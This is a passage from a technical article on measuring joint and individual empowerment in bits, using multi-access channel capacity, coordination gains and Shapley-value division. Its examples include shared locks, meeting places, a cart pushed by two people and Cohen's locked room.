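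The known baseline measures what an agent could do if it were told the others' plans. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) study a logic for what groups can enforce when agents choose in order and later agents can respond to earlier ones. At the exclusive-or light, whoever moves last and has seen the other's choice can always get the light they want. Adding the two people's empowerments gives 2 bits, twice what the light can show, because it treats both people as moving last. Capdepuy and colleagues make the related point that an agent can't know what another is doing at the same moment unless both draw on a common source.

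The equilibrium baseline is meant to measure what a member will have once everyone has adjusted, but there may be several equilibria. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid equilibria partly for that reason. They design a robot that increases people's power, which they measure in bits, based roughly on how many different goals a person could attain. The robot's model gives each person fixed beliefs about other people's behaviour. These beliefs can reflect social norms and needn't be correct. The model also assumes that each person expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. The robot can therefore work out how each person would act before it settles on its own policy.

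Heitzig and Potham deliberately assume that the person expects the worst, which gives the robot a reason to make commitments. They say the assumption is not meant to be realistic. Suppose a person and a robot each hold one of the lock's two buttons. A person who expects the robot not to press has no reason to try. If the robot commits to pressing, the person knows that they can decide whether the lock opens. When the robot scores the person's power, it instead uses its own actual policy and its prediction of how other people will behave, averaged over the goals they might have.

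Their later paper keeps the averaging over other people's possible goals, and assumes that people respond to the robot's past actions but not to its policy, which they can't observe. Heitzig and Potham also mention an alternative there, which is to define a group's power directly by the collective goals its members could attain together. Like joint empowerment, this would remove the need for a baseline among the members, although the group would still need one for everybody outside it.

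Measuring the difference one agent made to a person's empowerment takes two baselines for that person. Yang and colleagues use two when they compare their trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The user and the bystander follow fixed policies in both cases. Yang and colleagues state that this is not an equilibrium analysis, and concede that real people might adapt after repeated disempowerment.

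Whether an assistant has empowered a bystander can depend on the reference behavior it is compared with. Suppose the two share the exclusive-or light, the bystander presses half the time, and the assistant presses at random one time in ten. The bystander's actions then carry 0.53 bits to the light. If the assistant pressed at random half the time, they would carry 0 bits, so by that comparison the assistant has empowered the bystander. But they would carry 1 bit if the assistant never pressed, and compared with that, the assistant has removed nearly half of the bystander's influence.

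## When a group can do more than the sum of its members

Once we have fixed a baseline, we can subtract the sum of the individual empowerments from joint empowerment. Independent-choice empowerment lies between the two in meaning, if not always in size, and it splits the difference into two parts:

joint − sum = (independent-choice − sum) + (joint − independent-choice)

The right bracket is the coordination gain, which is never negative. The left bracket, which we can call the independent surplus, is positive if people who choose separately can do more than the sum of their individual empowerments, and negative if they can do less. The surplus changes with the baseline because that sum does. The coordination gain doesn't include individual empowerments, so it is the same under every baseline.

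Capdepuy and colleagues define the two group capacities but don't write down this split, which is plain arithmetic on their definitions.

### Outcomes that take several people

For the lock that needs two people to press, the individual empowerments sum to 0 under the idle baseline, while the joint empowerment is 1 bit. The pair can reach that bit without coordinating, because one person can press every time while the other presses half the time. The independent surplus is therefore 1 bit and the coordination gain is 0.

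The surplus can be much larger than 1 bit. Suppose a crane can leave its load in any of eight positions, including where it already hangs, but the controls work only while a second person holds down a safety pedal. Neither person can move the load alone. Together they can choose among eight outcomes, so their joint empowerment is 3 bits. They don't need to coordinate here either, because one can keep the pedal down while the other picks a position.

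In a world without noise, the coordination gain is zero if one member has an action that lets the other reach every outcome. Holding the pedal down is such an action, and so is pressing one's own button on the lock.

This kind of surplus exists only relative to a baseline in which the others aren't helping. The operator has 3 bits if we assume the pedal is down. The person at the pedal has 1 bit if the operator is known to be aiming at a new position, since they decide whether the load moves. The sum is then 4 bits and the independent surplus is −1. The idle baseline is still useful for measuring how much each person depends on the other. When the person at the pedal goes home, the operator's empowerment drops from 3 bits to 0.

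### Outcomes that take matching choices

Two friends without phones each go to one of 15 places in town, and they meet only if they pick the same one. Suppose the outcome is only whether and where they meet. There are 16 possible outcomes (a meeting at any of the 15 places, or no meeting), so their joint empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

If they choose separately, they are less likely to meet the more places they choose among. If each picks evenly among all 15 places, they meet only one day in 15 on average, and the mutual information is about 0.61 bits. If each independently picks evenly between the same two places, they meet at each one a quarter of the time and miss each other half the time, which raises the mutual information to 1.5 bits.

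They can't do much better than that by choosing independently, however many places the town has, because independent choice always gives less than 1.6 bits. To prove this, let the first friend go to place i with probability pᵢ and the second with probability qᵢ, so that they meet there with probability mᵢ = pᵢqᵢ.

1. The square root of a product is never more than the average of the two numbers, so √mᵢ ≤ (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. The p's add up to 1 and so do the q's, so the square roots of all the meeting probabilities add up to at most 1.
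2. For any probability x, the quantity x log₂(1/x) is at most 0.531 (it peaks at x = 1/e).
3. Place i contributes mᵢ log₂(1/mᵢ) to the entropy of the outcome. This equals 2√mᵢ × √mᵢ log₂(1/√mᵢ), which by step 2 is at most 1.062 √mᵢ. By step 1, all the places together contribute at most 1.062 bits.
4. The outcome "no meeting" contributes at most 0.531 bits, again by step 2. The total is at most 1.593.

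The outcome has no noise, so the mutual information equals the outcome's entropy. With a thousand places, joint empowerment is almost 10 bits, while independent choice gives less than 1.6 bits. The two people with 31-position dials face the same problem, so this proof lowers the limit on their independent choice from 2 bits to 1.6.

As with the dials, each friend has 1 bit if the other's choice is known, so the sum is 2 bits. In the town with 15 places, the independent surplus is therefore between −0.5 and −0.4 bits, and the coordination gain is between 2.4 and 2.5 bits. Joint empowerment exceeds the sum by 2 bits, all of it due to coordination.

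### Does coordination at most double a group's empowerment?

Capdepuy and colleagues computed the coordination gain for 1,500,625 small channels to find out how large it can be. Each channel had two agents with two actions each and four possible outcomes. They allowed only probabilities that are multiples of a quarter, which leaves 35 distributions over the outcomes for each of the four pairs of actions, or 35⁴ channels. Joint capacity was never more than twice the capacity with independent choice. They also searched channels of other sizes without finding an exception, though they don't list the sizes, and they suggested that coordination can at most double capacity.

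In some channels, coordination does double a pair's empowerment. Suppose two people vote on which of two films to watch, and a coin toss settles a split vote. Capdepuy and colleagues call this channel "totalistic". Two people who agree beforehand can always get the film they settled on, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit. If they choose their votes independently, they do best by each voting at random. They then disagree half the time and the coin decides, which leaves 0.5 bits. To be sure of producing a particular sequence that includes both films, the pair would have to coordinate.

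Like the dials, the 15 meeting places break the suggested limit, since joint empowerment is 4 bits and twice 1.6 is only 3.2. Nine places are already enough, because log₂ 10 is 3.32. Such cases could hardly have turned up in the main survey, where each agent had two actions. A pair then has at most four combinations, and so at most 2 bits, and the loss from failing to match is small when there are only two options. Channels with nine or more actions per agent are far too numerous to survey evenly.

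Capdepuy and colleagues also supported their suggestion with a 1987 result by J. Thomas on feedback, in which senders see what the receiver got. Thomas showed that feedback can at most double the total capacity when the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), and that for any channel with k senders it can multiply the total capacity by at most k, which is again a factor of two for two senders. But senders who rely on feedback must use the channel to build up common knowledge, while joint empowerment lets them match their choices from the start. So Thomas's limit applies to the two friends if they learn only from past outcomes, though their joint empowerment can exceed it.

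In *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels*, Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues (2022) constructed a channel much like the meeting-place example. They wanted to know how far joint capacity can overstate what independent senders achieve, since engineers use joint capacity as an upper limit that is easy to compute. Their channel is based on a guessing game in which two people each pick a number from 1 to n and guess the other's number. If both guesses are right, the output shows both numbers, and otherwise it shows a random pair of numbers.

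Each person's own number and guess together specify one of n² pairs, and both guesses are right exactly when the two people specify the same pair. This is the meeting problem with n² places and random noise instead of "no meeting". With ten numbers to choose from, joint empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Replacing "no meeting" with noise can only remove information, so independent choice still gives less than 1.6 bits.

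Seshadri and colleagues correctly conclude that the gap grows without limit as n grows, but they are wrong that the capacity with independent choice tends to zero. If one person always names the same pair and the other either names it or doesn't, nearly 1 bit gets through when n is large. Their conclusion still holds because the capacity with independent choice stays bounded.

The same paper has an example where coordination is necessary to reach the maximum but adds little. Two people share a three-by-three grid. One picks a row and fills it with zeros and ones that have an even sum, and the other picks a column and fills it with zeros and ones that have an odd sum. If they agree on the cell where the row and column cross, the output shows which row and column they picked. Otherwise it shows a random row and column. No single way of filling the grid works for every row and column, because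 three even rows have an even total and three odd columns have an odd one, but a fixed plan can work for eight of the nine crossings. Seshadri and colleagues prove that independent choice gives at most 3.02 bits, compared with log₂ 9 = 3.17 with coordination. The pair loses little by choosing independently because only one crossing in nine goes wrong, whereas two friends who pick evenly among 15 places miss each other 14 days in 15.

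### How little correlation it takes

The display that counts switches reads A + B, where each person's action is 0 or 1. Coordination raises the information the pair can send through it from 1.5 bits to 1.585, a gain of 0.085. Capdepuy and colleagues also computed how much correlation this takes. In the best coordinated behaviour, both switches are on a third of the time, both are off a third of the time, and each of the two mixed positions occurs a sixth of the time. The mutual information between the two people's actions is then only 0.082 bits, slightly less than the gain.

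This surprised Capdepuy and colleagues, who had expected the amount of correlation to limit the gain, as it did for most of the channels in their survey. They wrote that the reason wasn't clear, and conjectured that the channel somehow uses the shared information twice.

The information that reaches the display is the entropy of the two actions minus the uncertainty about them that remains after the display is read. If both people choose at random, the actions have 2 bits of entropy. Half the time the display reads 1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whose switch is on, so the average loss is 0.5 bits and 1.5 bits remain. In the coordinated case, the correlation lowers the entropy of the actions by 0.082 bits. But the display now reads 1 only a third of the time, so the average loss falls by 0.167 bits, to 0.333. Because the loss falls by more than the entropy does, more information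 reaches the display.

The ratio of gain to correlation is far higher when the correlation is weaker. Suppose the two switches match 51 percent of the time instead of 50. The correlation is then about 0.0003 bits, and the pair gains 0.0097 bits, more than 30 times as much. This is because a small departure from independence reduces the ambiguity in proportion to its size, but reduces the variety only in proportion to its square. Capdepuy and colleagues mention unpublished numerical results in which the effect was even stronger at rates below capacity, which fits this pattern.

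Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2015) proved that this is general in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation (Extended Version)*. They add a "cooperation facilitator" to a channel with two senders. The facilitator learns something about what each sender wants to send and returns a limited number of bits to each of them. If coordination helps at all in a channel with finitely many actions, the gain per returned bit grows without limit as the number of returned bits goes to zero. Their 2016 paper, *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, extends this to any number of senders, under the stricter condition that the improved behaviour uses only combinations of actions that already occur under the best independent behaviour. The A + B channel meets that condition.

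The word "unbounded" in the title refers to the gain per shared bit. The total gain on the A + B channel is at most 0.085 bits, however much the senders share. *Can Negligible Cooperation Increase Capacity?* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2018) shows that the capacity has no jump at zero cooperation, as long as the senders only need a small error probability on average over all messages. It starts at the independent figure and rises very steeply.

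A small hint can also produce a large total gain. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) describes two people who each pick one of 2ᵐ numbers. A fixed table marks every pair of numbers as good or bad. The outcome shows both numbers if the pair is good and only an error mark if it is bad. Good pairs are rare in every large block of the table, so people who choose separately mostly get the error mark unless they restrict themselves to few numbers. But every row and column has at least one good pair in each run of somewhat more than m entries. A facilitator who knows both people's intentions can therefore steer one of them to a good pair with a hint of little more than log₂ m bits.

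For large m, the pair can get close to 2m bits with coordination and at most about 1.24m without it. Coordination therefore adds at least about 0.76m bits, far more than the hint contains. But the total with coordination is still only between 1.6 and 2 times the total without it, so this family of channels is consistent with the doubling suggestion.

Coordination gains also depend on small details. Capdepuy and colleagues computed these gains for the two agents on a line, who can step left, step right or stay put, at three different starting distances. If both step into the same empty cell, each has an equal chance of getting it. The table gives all values in bits, with each agent's individual empowerment calculated as if its neighbour stays where it is.

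| Starting position | Sum | Independent choice | Joint | Independent surplus | Coordination gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 | +0.5 | 0.08 |
| One empty cell between them | 3.17 | 2.92 | 3 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| Two empty cells between them | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0 | 0 |

When the agents are side by side, one can follow the other into arrangements that neither could bring about if the other stayed still. By coordinating, they can favour the combinations of moves that can be identified from the outcome, and they gain the same 0.085 bits as the two people at the display. With one empty cell between them, each agent can reach three cells if the other stays still. But they can't both be in the middle cell, so they have eight arrangements instead of nine, and joint empowerment falls below the sum. With two empty cells between them, neither can affect where the other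 ends up, and both parts of the difference are zero.

If the agents can only step left or right, the coordination gain is zero at all three distances. Capdepuy and colleagues point out how much difference it makes to add one action, doing nothing.

### Two people pushing a cart

When there is noise, coordination has another use, which is that people can combine their strength. Suppose two people push a cart forwards or backwards along a bumpy floor. The distance that the cart moves is the sum of their pushes plus a random jolt. The jolt has a Gaussian distribution with a mean square of 1, and each person's effort is limited, so that their push may also have a mean square of at most 1. (Without a limit on effort, empowerment would be infinite, because a strong enough push makes any jolt negligible.)

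The capacity of this kind of channel is ½ log₂(1 + S), where S is the largest possible mean square of the total push divided by the mean square of the noise.

- One person pushing while the other stands still has S = 1, which gives 0.5 bits. The two individual figures add up to 1 bit.
- If both push and choose independently, they sometimes push the same way and sometimes against each other. On average this cancels out, so the mean squares simply add. S is 2, and the pair has 0.79 bits.
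- If they always push equally hard in the same direction, the total push is twice as large and its mean square is four times as large. S is 4, and the pair has 1.16 bits.

Joint empowerment exceeds the sum of the individual empowerments by 0.16 bits. The independent surplus is −0.21 bits because the people share one cart, so when they push separately, each one's push obscures the effect of the other's. Pushing in step more than makes up for this, with a coordination gain of 0.37 bits.

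The negative part again comes from the baseline. If we calculate each person's empowerment assuming that the other pushes at random and unseen, the other's push adds noise. Each person then has only 0.29 bits, and the independent surplus is +0.21 bits. The value for independent choice is halfway between the two sums, as the two-sided rule requires.

Whether the pair has more empowerment than the sum depends on how strong their pushes are compared with the noise. If each push has a hundredth of the noise's mean square, each person can barely move the cart and has about 0.007 bits alone, but the pair has 0.028 bits when they push in step, nearly twice the sum. If each push has a hundred times the noise's mean square, one person can already place the cart precisely, so a second adds little. Each has 3.33 bits alone, and the pair has 4.32 bits together, well below the sum of 6.66.

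Two agents can benefit even if their pushes are only partly correlated. If the correlation coefficient is ρ, S is 2 + 2ρ. A hundredth of a bit of shared information allows a ρ of about 0.12, which raises the pair's empowerment by 0.054 bits. Cutting the shared information to a hundredth of that reduces the gain only to about a tenth. Noorzad and colleagues prove that in Gaussian channels, for small amounts of sharing, the gain is at least proportional to the square root of the shared rate. Their 2016 paper shows that, for any number of senders, the gain per shared bit grows without limit as the shared rate approaches zero, as long as at least two of the senders have some power to send.

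In the cart example, if n people each have unit effort and the noise stays the same, the individual empowerments add up to n/2 bits, independent choice gives ½ log₂(1 + n), and joint empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + n²). Joint empowerment is 1.66 bits for three people, against a sum of 1.5, and 2.04 bits for four, against a sum of 2. With five people it is below the sum, at 2.35 bits against 2.5. The coordination gain rises with each new person, but the independent surplus falls faster.

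## When a group can do less than the sum of its members

Five people who push a cart in step have slightly less joint empowerment than the sum of their individual empowerments. A hundred people have far less, 6.64 bits compared with a sum of 50 bits. Adding bits corresponds to multiplying the number of options. If two people can each choose among eight results, their empowerments add up to 6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 8 × 8 = 64. This sum equals their joint empowerment only if the 64 combinations of choices lead to 64 different results.

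In a world without noise, the shortfall is therefore

sum − joint = log₂(K₁ × K₂ × … × Kₙ / K)

where Kᵢ is the number of outcomes that member i can reach and K is the number that the group can reach. Individual figures from here on assume that the others do nothing, except where another baseline appears.

### The same outcome counted twice

Suppose two people share a radio with eight stations, and each has a remote control that can select any station. Each person has 3 bits of empowerment, so their individual empowerments sum to 6 bits. Together they can still only choose among those eight stations, so their joint empowerment is also 3 bits. A third person with a remote would raise the sum to 9 bits but leave the joint empowerment at 3.

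The spare remote is still useful, because the pair keeps all 3 bits if one battery dies. Joint empowerment doesn't measure this benefit, since it is the same with one remote as with two. To see the redundancy, we have to remove a member and recalculate.

Now suppose the radio is on station 4, one remote reaches only stations 1 to 4, and the other reaches only stations 4 to 8. The only option the two people now share is leaving the radio on station 4. Their individual empowerments add up to log₂(4 × 5) = 4.32 bits, but their joint empowerment is still 3 bits. The sum is too high here because one person's choice can rule out the other's. For example, the radio can't play stations 2 and 7 at once.

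### Ten people and one exit

In 1983 the philosopher G. A. Cohen described a case in which only the second cause is present. Ten people are in a locked room with a key within reach. Whoever takes the key can leave, but the door lets only one person out and then closes for good. Cohen supposed that nobody actually leaves.

Suppose that at most one of ten people can leave. If the other nine stay put, each person can either leave or stay, so each has an individual empowerment of 1 bit. These sum to 10 bits, which would be the group's joint empowerment if all 1,024 combinations of leaving and staying were possible. Only 11 are possible, because either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, so the joint empowerment is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits.

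Cohen used the room to answer the claim that workers under capitalism are free because each of them can rise out of the working class. He replied that each may be free to rise, but the class as a whole is not, because each worker can leave only if the others do not.

Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares Cohen's room with one that everybody can leave, one after another. Most theorists of freedom assume that a society's freedom is the sum of its members' individual freedoms. If no one leaves either room, that sum seems to be the same in both, although the second room is plainly freer. The same puzzle arises for empowerment, because individual empowerments add up to 10 bits in each room, but joint empowerment is 3.46 bits in Cohen's room and 10 bits in the other.

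One response is to count only "compossible" freedoms, those that people can all exercise together. John Gray objected that a telephone network can't carry everyone's call at once, yet we don't conclude that its subscribers are unfree. Joint empowerment avoids this objection because it comes in degrees. Take an exchange with 1,000 subscribers and lines for 100 calls, where the outcome is the list of people who are on the phone. The subscribers' joint empowerment is about 465 bits, far less than the 1,000-bit sum of their individual empowerments but far more than the zero bits they would have without an exchange.

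The philosopher Ian Carter applies a similar idea to a single person by counting the sets of options that the person can exercise together. A gunman who demands your money or your life lets you keep either one but not both, so three of the four combinations remain, or 1.58 bits instead of 2. Matthew Kramer adds that options differ in quality, so leaving Cohen's room is worth less when doing so traps nine others. Empowerment doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts outcomes regardless of their value.

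Schmidt prefers to keep adding up individual freedoms but to change how each person's freedom is measured. He draws on the republican view of freedom, which holds that people are less free if others have unchecked power over them, even if the others never use it. Each person in Cohen's room could shut in the other nine by leaving first, so each is less free than in the second room. In terms of empowerment, this resembles changing the baseline to one where someone else is already on the way out. Each of those left then has 0 bits in Cohen's room but still has 1 bit in the second room. Schmidt's verdict is milder, since he grants that a person who can still leave first has some freedom.

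He also has a reason to distrust collective measures. One person belongs to a social class, a religious community and the set of people who share a surname, and someone has to decide which of these groups count. Joint empowerment doesn't settle this, because it can be calculated for any group.

Measured in bits, a shortage of exits can also look mild. If the door let at most three people leave, the group would have 176 possible outcomes, or 7.46 bits. If it let at most five leave, the group would have 9.32 bits, only 0.68 below the sum of the individual empowerments, although at least half of the people would still be locked in.

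The same shortfall can also lead to different empowerments one step later. In his thesis, Capdepuy describes two agents outside a bathroom that holds only one of them. Each can go in or stay out, so each has 1 bit. Together they can leave the room empty or put either agent inside, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. He then replaces the bathroom with a well that an agent can't climb out of without the other's help. The starting figures are the same. Once an agent has entered the bathroom, it keeps its 1 bit and the other has none. With the well, the agent outside keeps its 1 bit and the one inside has none.

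### Two agents who can't share a cell

When the two agents on a line start side by side in the experiment of Capdepuy and colleagues, the nine combinations of moves have these results:

| | B steps left | B stays | B steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A steps left** | AB·· | A·B· | A··B |
| **A stays** | ·AB· | ·AB· | ·A·B |
| **A steps right** | ·AB· | ·AB· | ··AB |

Four of the nine combinations of actions leave both agents where they began, because pushing against a neighbour has the same result as standing still. The other five each lead to a different end state, so the pair can reach six end states and has a joint empowerment of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. This is more than the sum of the individual empowerments when each agent's neighbour stays (2 bits), but less than the sum when each neighbour steps away (3.17 bits). The higher sum is log₂ 9, which would be the joint empowerment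 if all nine combinations led to different end states.

The agents reach 2.5 bits by choosing independently if each steps away half the time, stays a quarter of the time and pushes inwards a quarter of the time.

When two agents have one empty cell between them, their joint empowerment is 3 bits. If each assumes that the other will stay where it is, their individual empowerments add up to 3.17 bits, which is more than the joint value. But if each knows that the other is about to step into the gap, its individual empowerment drops to 1.17 bits, and the sum of 2.34 bits is less than the joint value.

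### Three classes of channel

Capdepuy and colleagues sort two-agent worlds into three classes according to how the agents' influences mix:

- In a non-interfering channel, such as the separate rooms, each agent's information ends up in a separate part of the outcome.
- In a weakly interfering channel, coordination doesn't raise the group's maximum, but what one agent can transmit depends on what the other is doing. The exclusive-or light is the standard example. With a shared coin, the two people can take turns, one holding still on heads and the other on tails, and each then transmits half a bit.
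- In a strongly interfering channel, joint empowerment is higher than independent-choice empowerment. The vote on two films belongs here, and so do the two agents side by side.

Agents can collide without interfering in this sense. Two neighbours who can only step left or right may bump into each other, but their channel is non-interfering because both moves can be inferred from any end state.

The class shows whether coordination helps, but not whether the group falls short of the sum. The table gives the lowest and highest sums, in bits, across all assumptions about the other agent.

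| World | Class | Joint | Lowest sum | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rooms | non-interfering | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lock, lamp or exclusive-or light | weakly interfering | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Vote on two films | strongly interfering | 1 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Display that counts switches | strongly interfering | 1.58 | 1 | 2 |
| Two agents side by side | strongly interfering | 2.58 | 2 | 3.17 |

The two voters together always have more empowerment than the sum of their individual empowerments. A lone voter can at best change the outcome from a coin toss to a certainty, which gives 0.32 bits of empowerment.

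In his thesis, Capdepuy proposed a quicker test for the first class. He calculated the synergy I(A;B|R), the term that separates the two sums in the two-sided rule, with both agents choosing evenly at random. He proposed that zero synergy indicates a non-interfering channel, though he wasn't sure this criterion was definite. The two agents side by side are a counterexample. Whenever they choose independently, their moves remain independent given the end state, because the four combinations with the same result pair each of two moves of A with each of two moves of B. The synergy is therefore zero, but coordination adds 0.085 bits.

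### The capacity region

For the display that counts switches, each person has 1 bit if the other's switch is fixed, which gives a sum of 2 bits. Both figures are correct, but the two people can't both have 1 bit at the same time. The capacity region is the set of pairs of rates (R_A, R_B) that they can achieve at the same time, where a person's rate is the number of bits per step that someone watching only the outcome can recover about that person's message.

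For people who choose independently, three bounds define the region:

- R_A ≤ I(A;R|B)
- R_B ≤ I(B;R|A)
- R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R)

The first two limits apply to each person as if the observer already knew the other's action, and the third applies to their total. For the display, the limits are 1 bit, 1 bit and 1.5 bits, so the allowed region is a square with one corner cut off.

```
second person's rate (bits)

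1.0 +------*
    |        \
    |           \
0.5 |             *
    |             |
    |             |
0.0 +------+------*   first person's rate (bits)
    0     0.5    1.0
```

The sum of 2 bits corresponds to the missing corner, where both rates would be 1. Along the sloping edge, the two people's rates add up to 1.5 bits, so one rate can rise only if the other falls by the same amount.

The two people can reach the corner at (1, 0.5) with each switch on half the time. The second person spells out a message over many days. The display reveals their switch only when it reads 0 or 2, which happens on half the days, so the message can get through at half a bit per day if it contains enough repetition to make up for the other days. Once the observer has recovered the message, they know where the second switch was on every day. They can then subtract it from the display and read the first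 person's switch exactly, at 1 bit per day.

A display that sometimes goes blank shrinks the region without changing its shape. *Spatially Coupled Codes over the Multiple Access Channel* (2011) gives the bounds when the display is blank a fraction ε of the time, and each is 1 − ε times its value without blanking. If the display is blank one day in ten, the bounds are 0.9 bits for each person and 1.35 bits for the two together.

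The region doesn't need a baseline, because it already covers everything the other person might do. The lock, the lamp and the exclusive-or light have very different sums of individual empowerments when the other person is idle, but all three have the same region, a triangle in which the two rates add up to at most 1 bit. However, the region doesn't show how the two people depend on each other. The first person can get a full bit at the lock only if the second keeps pressing, and at the lamp only if the second keeps away.

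For other channels, one pair of behaviours isn't enough to trace the whole region. An agent has 1.58 bits if its neighbour always steps away, but the neighbour then transmits nothing. When both transmit equally, each can have 1.25 bits. Finding the whole region means combining the bounds from many pairs of behaviours, and agents who want to alternate between two pairs need a shared schedule.

Since the agents can't see each other's simultaneous actions, Capdepuy and colleagues define a second region, in which each agent knows only what both knew beforehand. Capdepuy found that both people at the display can then transmit about 0.52 bits each, instead of 0.75. If both turn their switches on half the time at random, they transmit 0.5 bits each. Reaching 0.52 requires one person to keep their switch on about 70 percent of the time and the other about 30 percent, which makes the mixed readings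 less ambiguous.

### Dividing the total

The corners of the region correspond to the two orders in which the chain rule can count the members. At the display, the person counted first gets 0.5 bits and the other gets 1, so each person's credit depends on the order.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages each member's contribution over all the orders in which members can join, weighting every order equally. Each person at the display therefore gets (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 bits. *Attaining Fairness in Communication for Omniscience* (2019) uses the same average to divide the required communication among users who must all end up with the same information.

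In general, if v(S) is the empowerment of a subgroup S of n members, member m receives

φₘ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with m) − v(S)], summed over all subgroups S without m

The bracketed term is what m adds to S, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before m.

Suppose two people hold remotes for the eight-station radio and a third has the only switch for a lamp. The group has 3 + 1 = 4 bits. The Shapley value gives each person the average number of bits they add over every order in which the three could join the group. The person with the lamp switch always adds 1 bit. The first remote holder to join adds 3 bits and the second adds none, so each gets 1.5 on average. This is a compromise between the 3 bits either holder has alone and the 0 bits the group would lose if just one of them left.

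*Payoff Allocation of Service Coalition in Wireless Mesh Network* (2014), which gives the formula, claims that members always receive at least what they would have alone. The remote holders are a counterexample, since each receives 1.5 bits but would have 3 alone. The guarantee needs an extra condition, for example that merging two separate subgroups never lowers their combined total.

In game theory, a division is in the core if it gives every subgroup at least as much as it could get by itself. At the display, a division into 0.75 bits each is in the core if a person alone counts as having 0.5 bits because they can't see the other's switch. If each can claim 1 bit, as they could if they knew the other's switch, no division of the 1.5 bits satisfies both. The tutorial *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) describes a game in which users of a channel with Gaussian noise,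 like the bumpy floor under the cart, bargain over its capacity. The Shapley division is outside the core in that game, so some subgroup would do better by breaking away. An alternative rule based on the absence of envy gives a division in the core.

### What changes with many members

Zhai's *On the Capacity Region of Multiple Access Adder Channel* derives the capacity region for a display that shows how many switches are on, for any number of switches. The rates of any k members can add up to at most the entropy of the number of heads in k fair coin tosses, which is 1 bit for one member, 1.5 for two, 1.81 for three and 2.03 for four. (The paper's two-user example has ½ instead of 1.5, but its theorem gives 1.5.) The proof relies on Bernt Lindström's conjecture from the 1970s, which Zhai proved, that the total of several independent switches is most uncertain when each is on half the time.

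Each additional person adds less than the one before. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. In symbols, if S is part of a larger group T that doesn't include m, then

v(S with m) − v(S) ≥ v(T with m) − v(T)

A submodular group's joint empowerment can't exceed the sum of its members' individual empowerments, because each member adds at most what they would have alone. Cohen's room is submodular if people outside the group stay put, since k people together have log₂(k + 1) bits. The first person adds 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the tenth 0.14.

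Whether each new member adds less or more than the last can depend on whether the outsiders' actions are known. When three people work the display and choose at random, they add 1, 0.5 and 0.31 bits in turn if the outsiders' switches are known, and 0.31, 0.5 and 1 if they are unseen. The same reversal happens in any world where members choose independently according to fixed distributions. If outsiders' actions are known, a new member's contribution is I(Aₘ;R) conditioned on the actions of everyone still outside. Fewer people remain outside as the group grows, and conditioning on fewer independent actions never raises a contribution. If outsiders' actions are unseen, the contribution is conditioned on the actions of the people already inside, whose number grows, so contributions never fall.

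The Shapley value is the same either way, 0.60 bits each for three people, because reversing the order of counting turns one calculation into the other. *Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009) recommends treating a capacity region as a cooperative game and checking whether the game is convex, meaning here that contributions grow with the size of the group. In a convex game, the Shapley value always lies in the core.

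Joint empowerment is not submodular in general. If a vault opens when any two of ten keyholders use their keys, and keyholders outside the group being measured do nothing, the first keyholder to join the group adds 0 bits, the second adds 1 bit and the other eight add nothing. The individual empowerments sum to 0 bits, but all ten together have 1 bit, so each keyholder's Shapley value is 0.1 bits.

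In large groups, the joint empowerment can be far from the sum of the individual empowerments. Suppose a hundred people each have a switch and a display shows how many are on. If each person's empowerment is calculated with the other switches fixed and known, each has 1 bit and the sum is 100 bits. If the others set their switches at random and unseen, each person has about 0.007 bits and the sum is about 0.7 bits. The group can transmit 4.37 bits if its members choose independently and log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 bits if they coordinate.

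## What joint empowerment assumes about communication and shared choice

The hundred people with switches have 6.66 bits of joint empowerment only if they can make the display show any number from 0 to 100. To make it show 37, exactly 37 of them must turn their switches on, so each person must know whether they are among the 37. Joint empowerment assumes they have this knowledge, because it is maximized over every joint distribution p(a,b). The group therefore gets the same figure as a single person who controls every switch.

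Unlike that person, the members of a real group have to communicate to find out what the others are going to do. They also have to agree to follow a common plan.

### What a shared signal adds

In the model of Capdepuy and colleagues, the two agents' actions can match only through the common variable C. Since C affects the world only through the actions, the chain rule gives

I(A,B;R) = I(C;R) + I(A,B;R|C)

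The first term is what the outcome reveals about the signal. The second is what the outcome reveals about the actions to someone who already knows the signal. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that the second term never exceeds independent-choice empowerment:

1. I(A,B;R|C) is an average, over the possible signals c, of the information that the pair transmits when the signal is c.
2. Once the signal is known, the two agents choose independently. What they transmit is then at most their independent-choice empowerment, by the definition of that maximum.
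3. An average of numbers that all lie below a limit also lies below it.

A shared signal can therefore raise the total only through I(C;R), and the coordination gain can't be larger than that term.

The display that counts two switches illustrates this split. Suppose both people watch the same coin. On heads, each turns their switch on with probability 0.79, and on tails with probability 0.21. The three readings are then equally likely, so the pair transmits its full joint empowerment of 1.585 bits. Of this, 0.430 bits are about the coin and 1.155 bits are about what the two people did given the coin. Without the coin, they could transmit 1.5 bits about their own choices. They therefore give up 0.345 bits of their own influence and gain 0.430 bits about the coin, for a coordination gain of 0.085 bits.

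The proof assumes that C reveals nothing about the state of the world. If the wires behind a panel are crossed on half of all days, a signal that tells both people whether they are crossed that day can raise the second term too.

### A coin or a decision

The two friends choosing among 15 meeting places have 4 bits of joint empowerment, but less than 1.6 bits if they choose independently. By the theorem, at least 2.4 of the 4 bits must be information about their shared signal, so it matters what that signal is.

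Suppose a radio station broadcasts one of sixteen random numbers every morning. The friends use fifteen of the numbers to pick a place to meet, and on the sixteenth they don't meet. They meet at every place equally often, and the formula gives them 4 bits. But neither friend chose the place, and the real influence over where they meet belongs to whoever could rig the broadcast. If one of the friends wants to go to the museum today, that doesn't make them any more likely to meet there.

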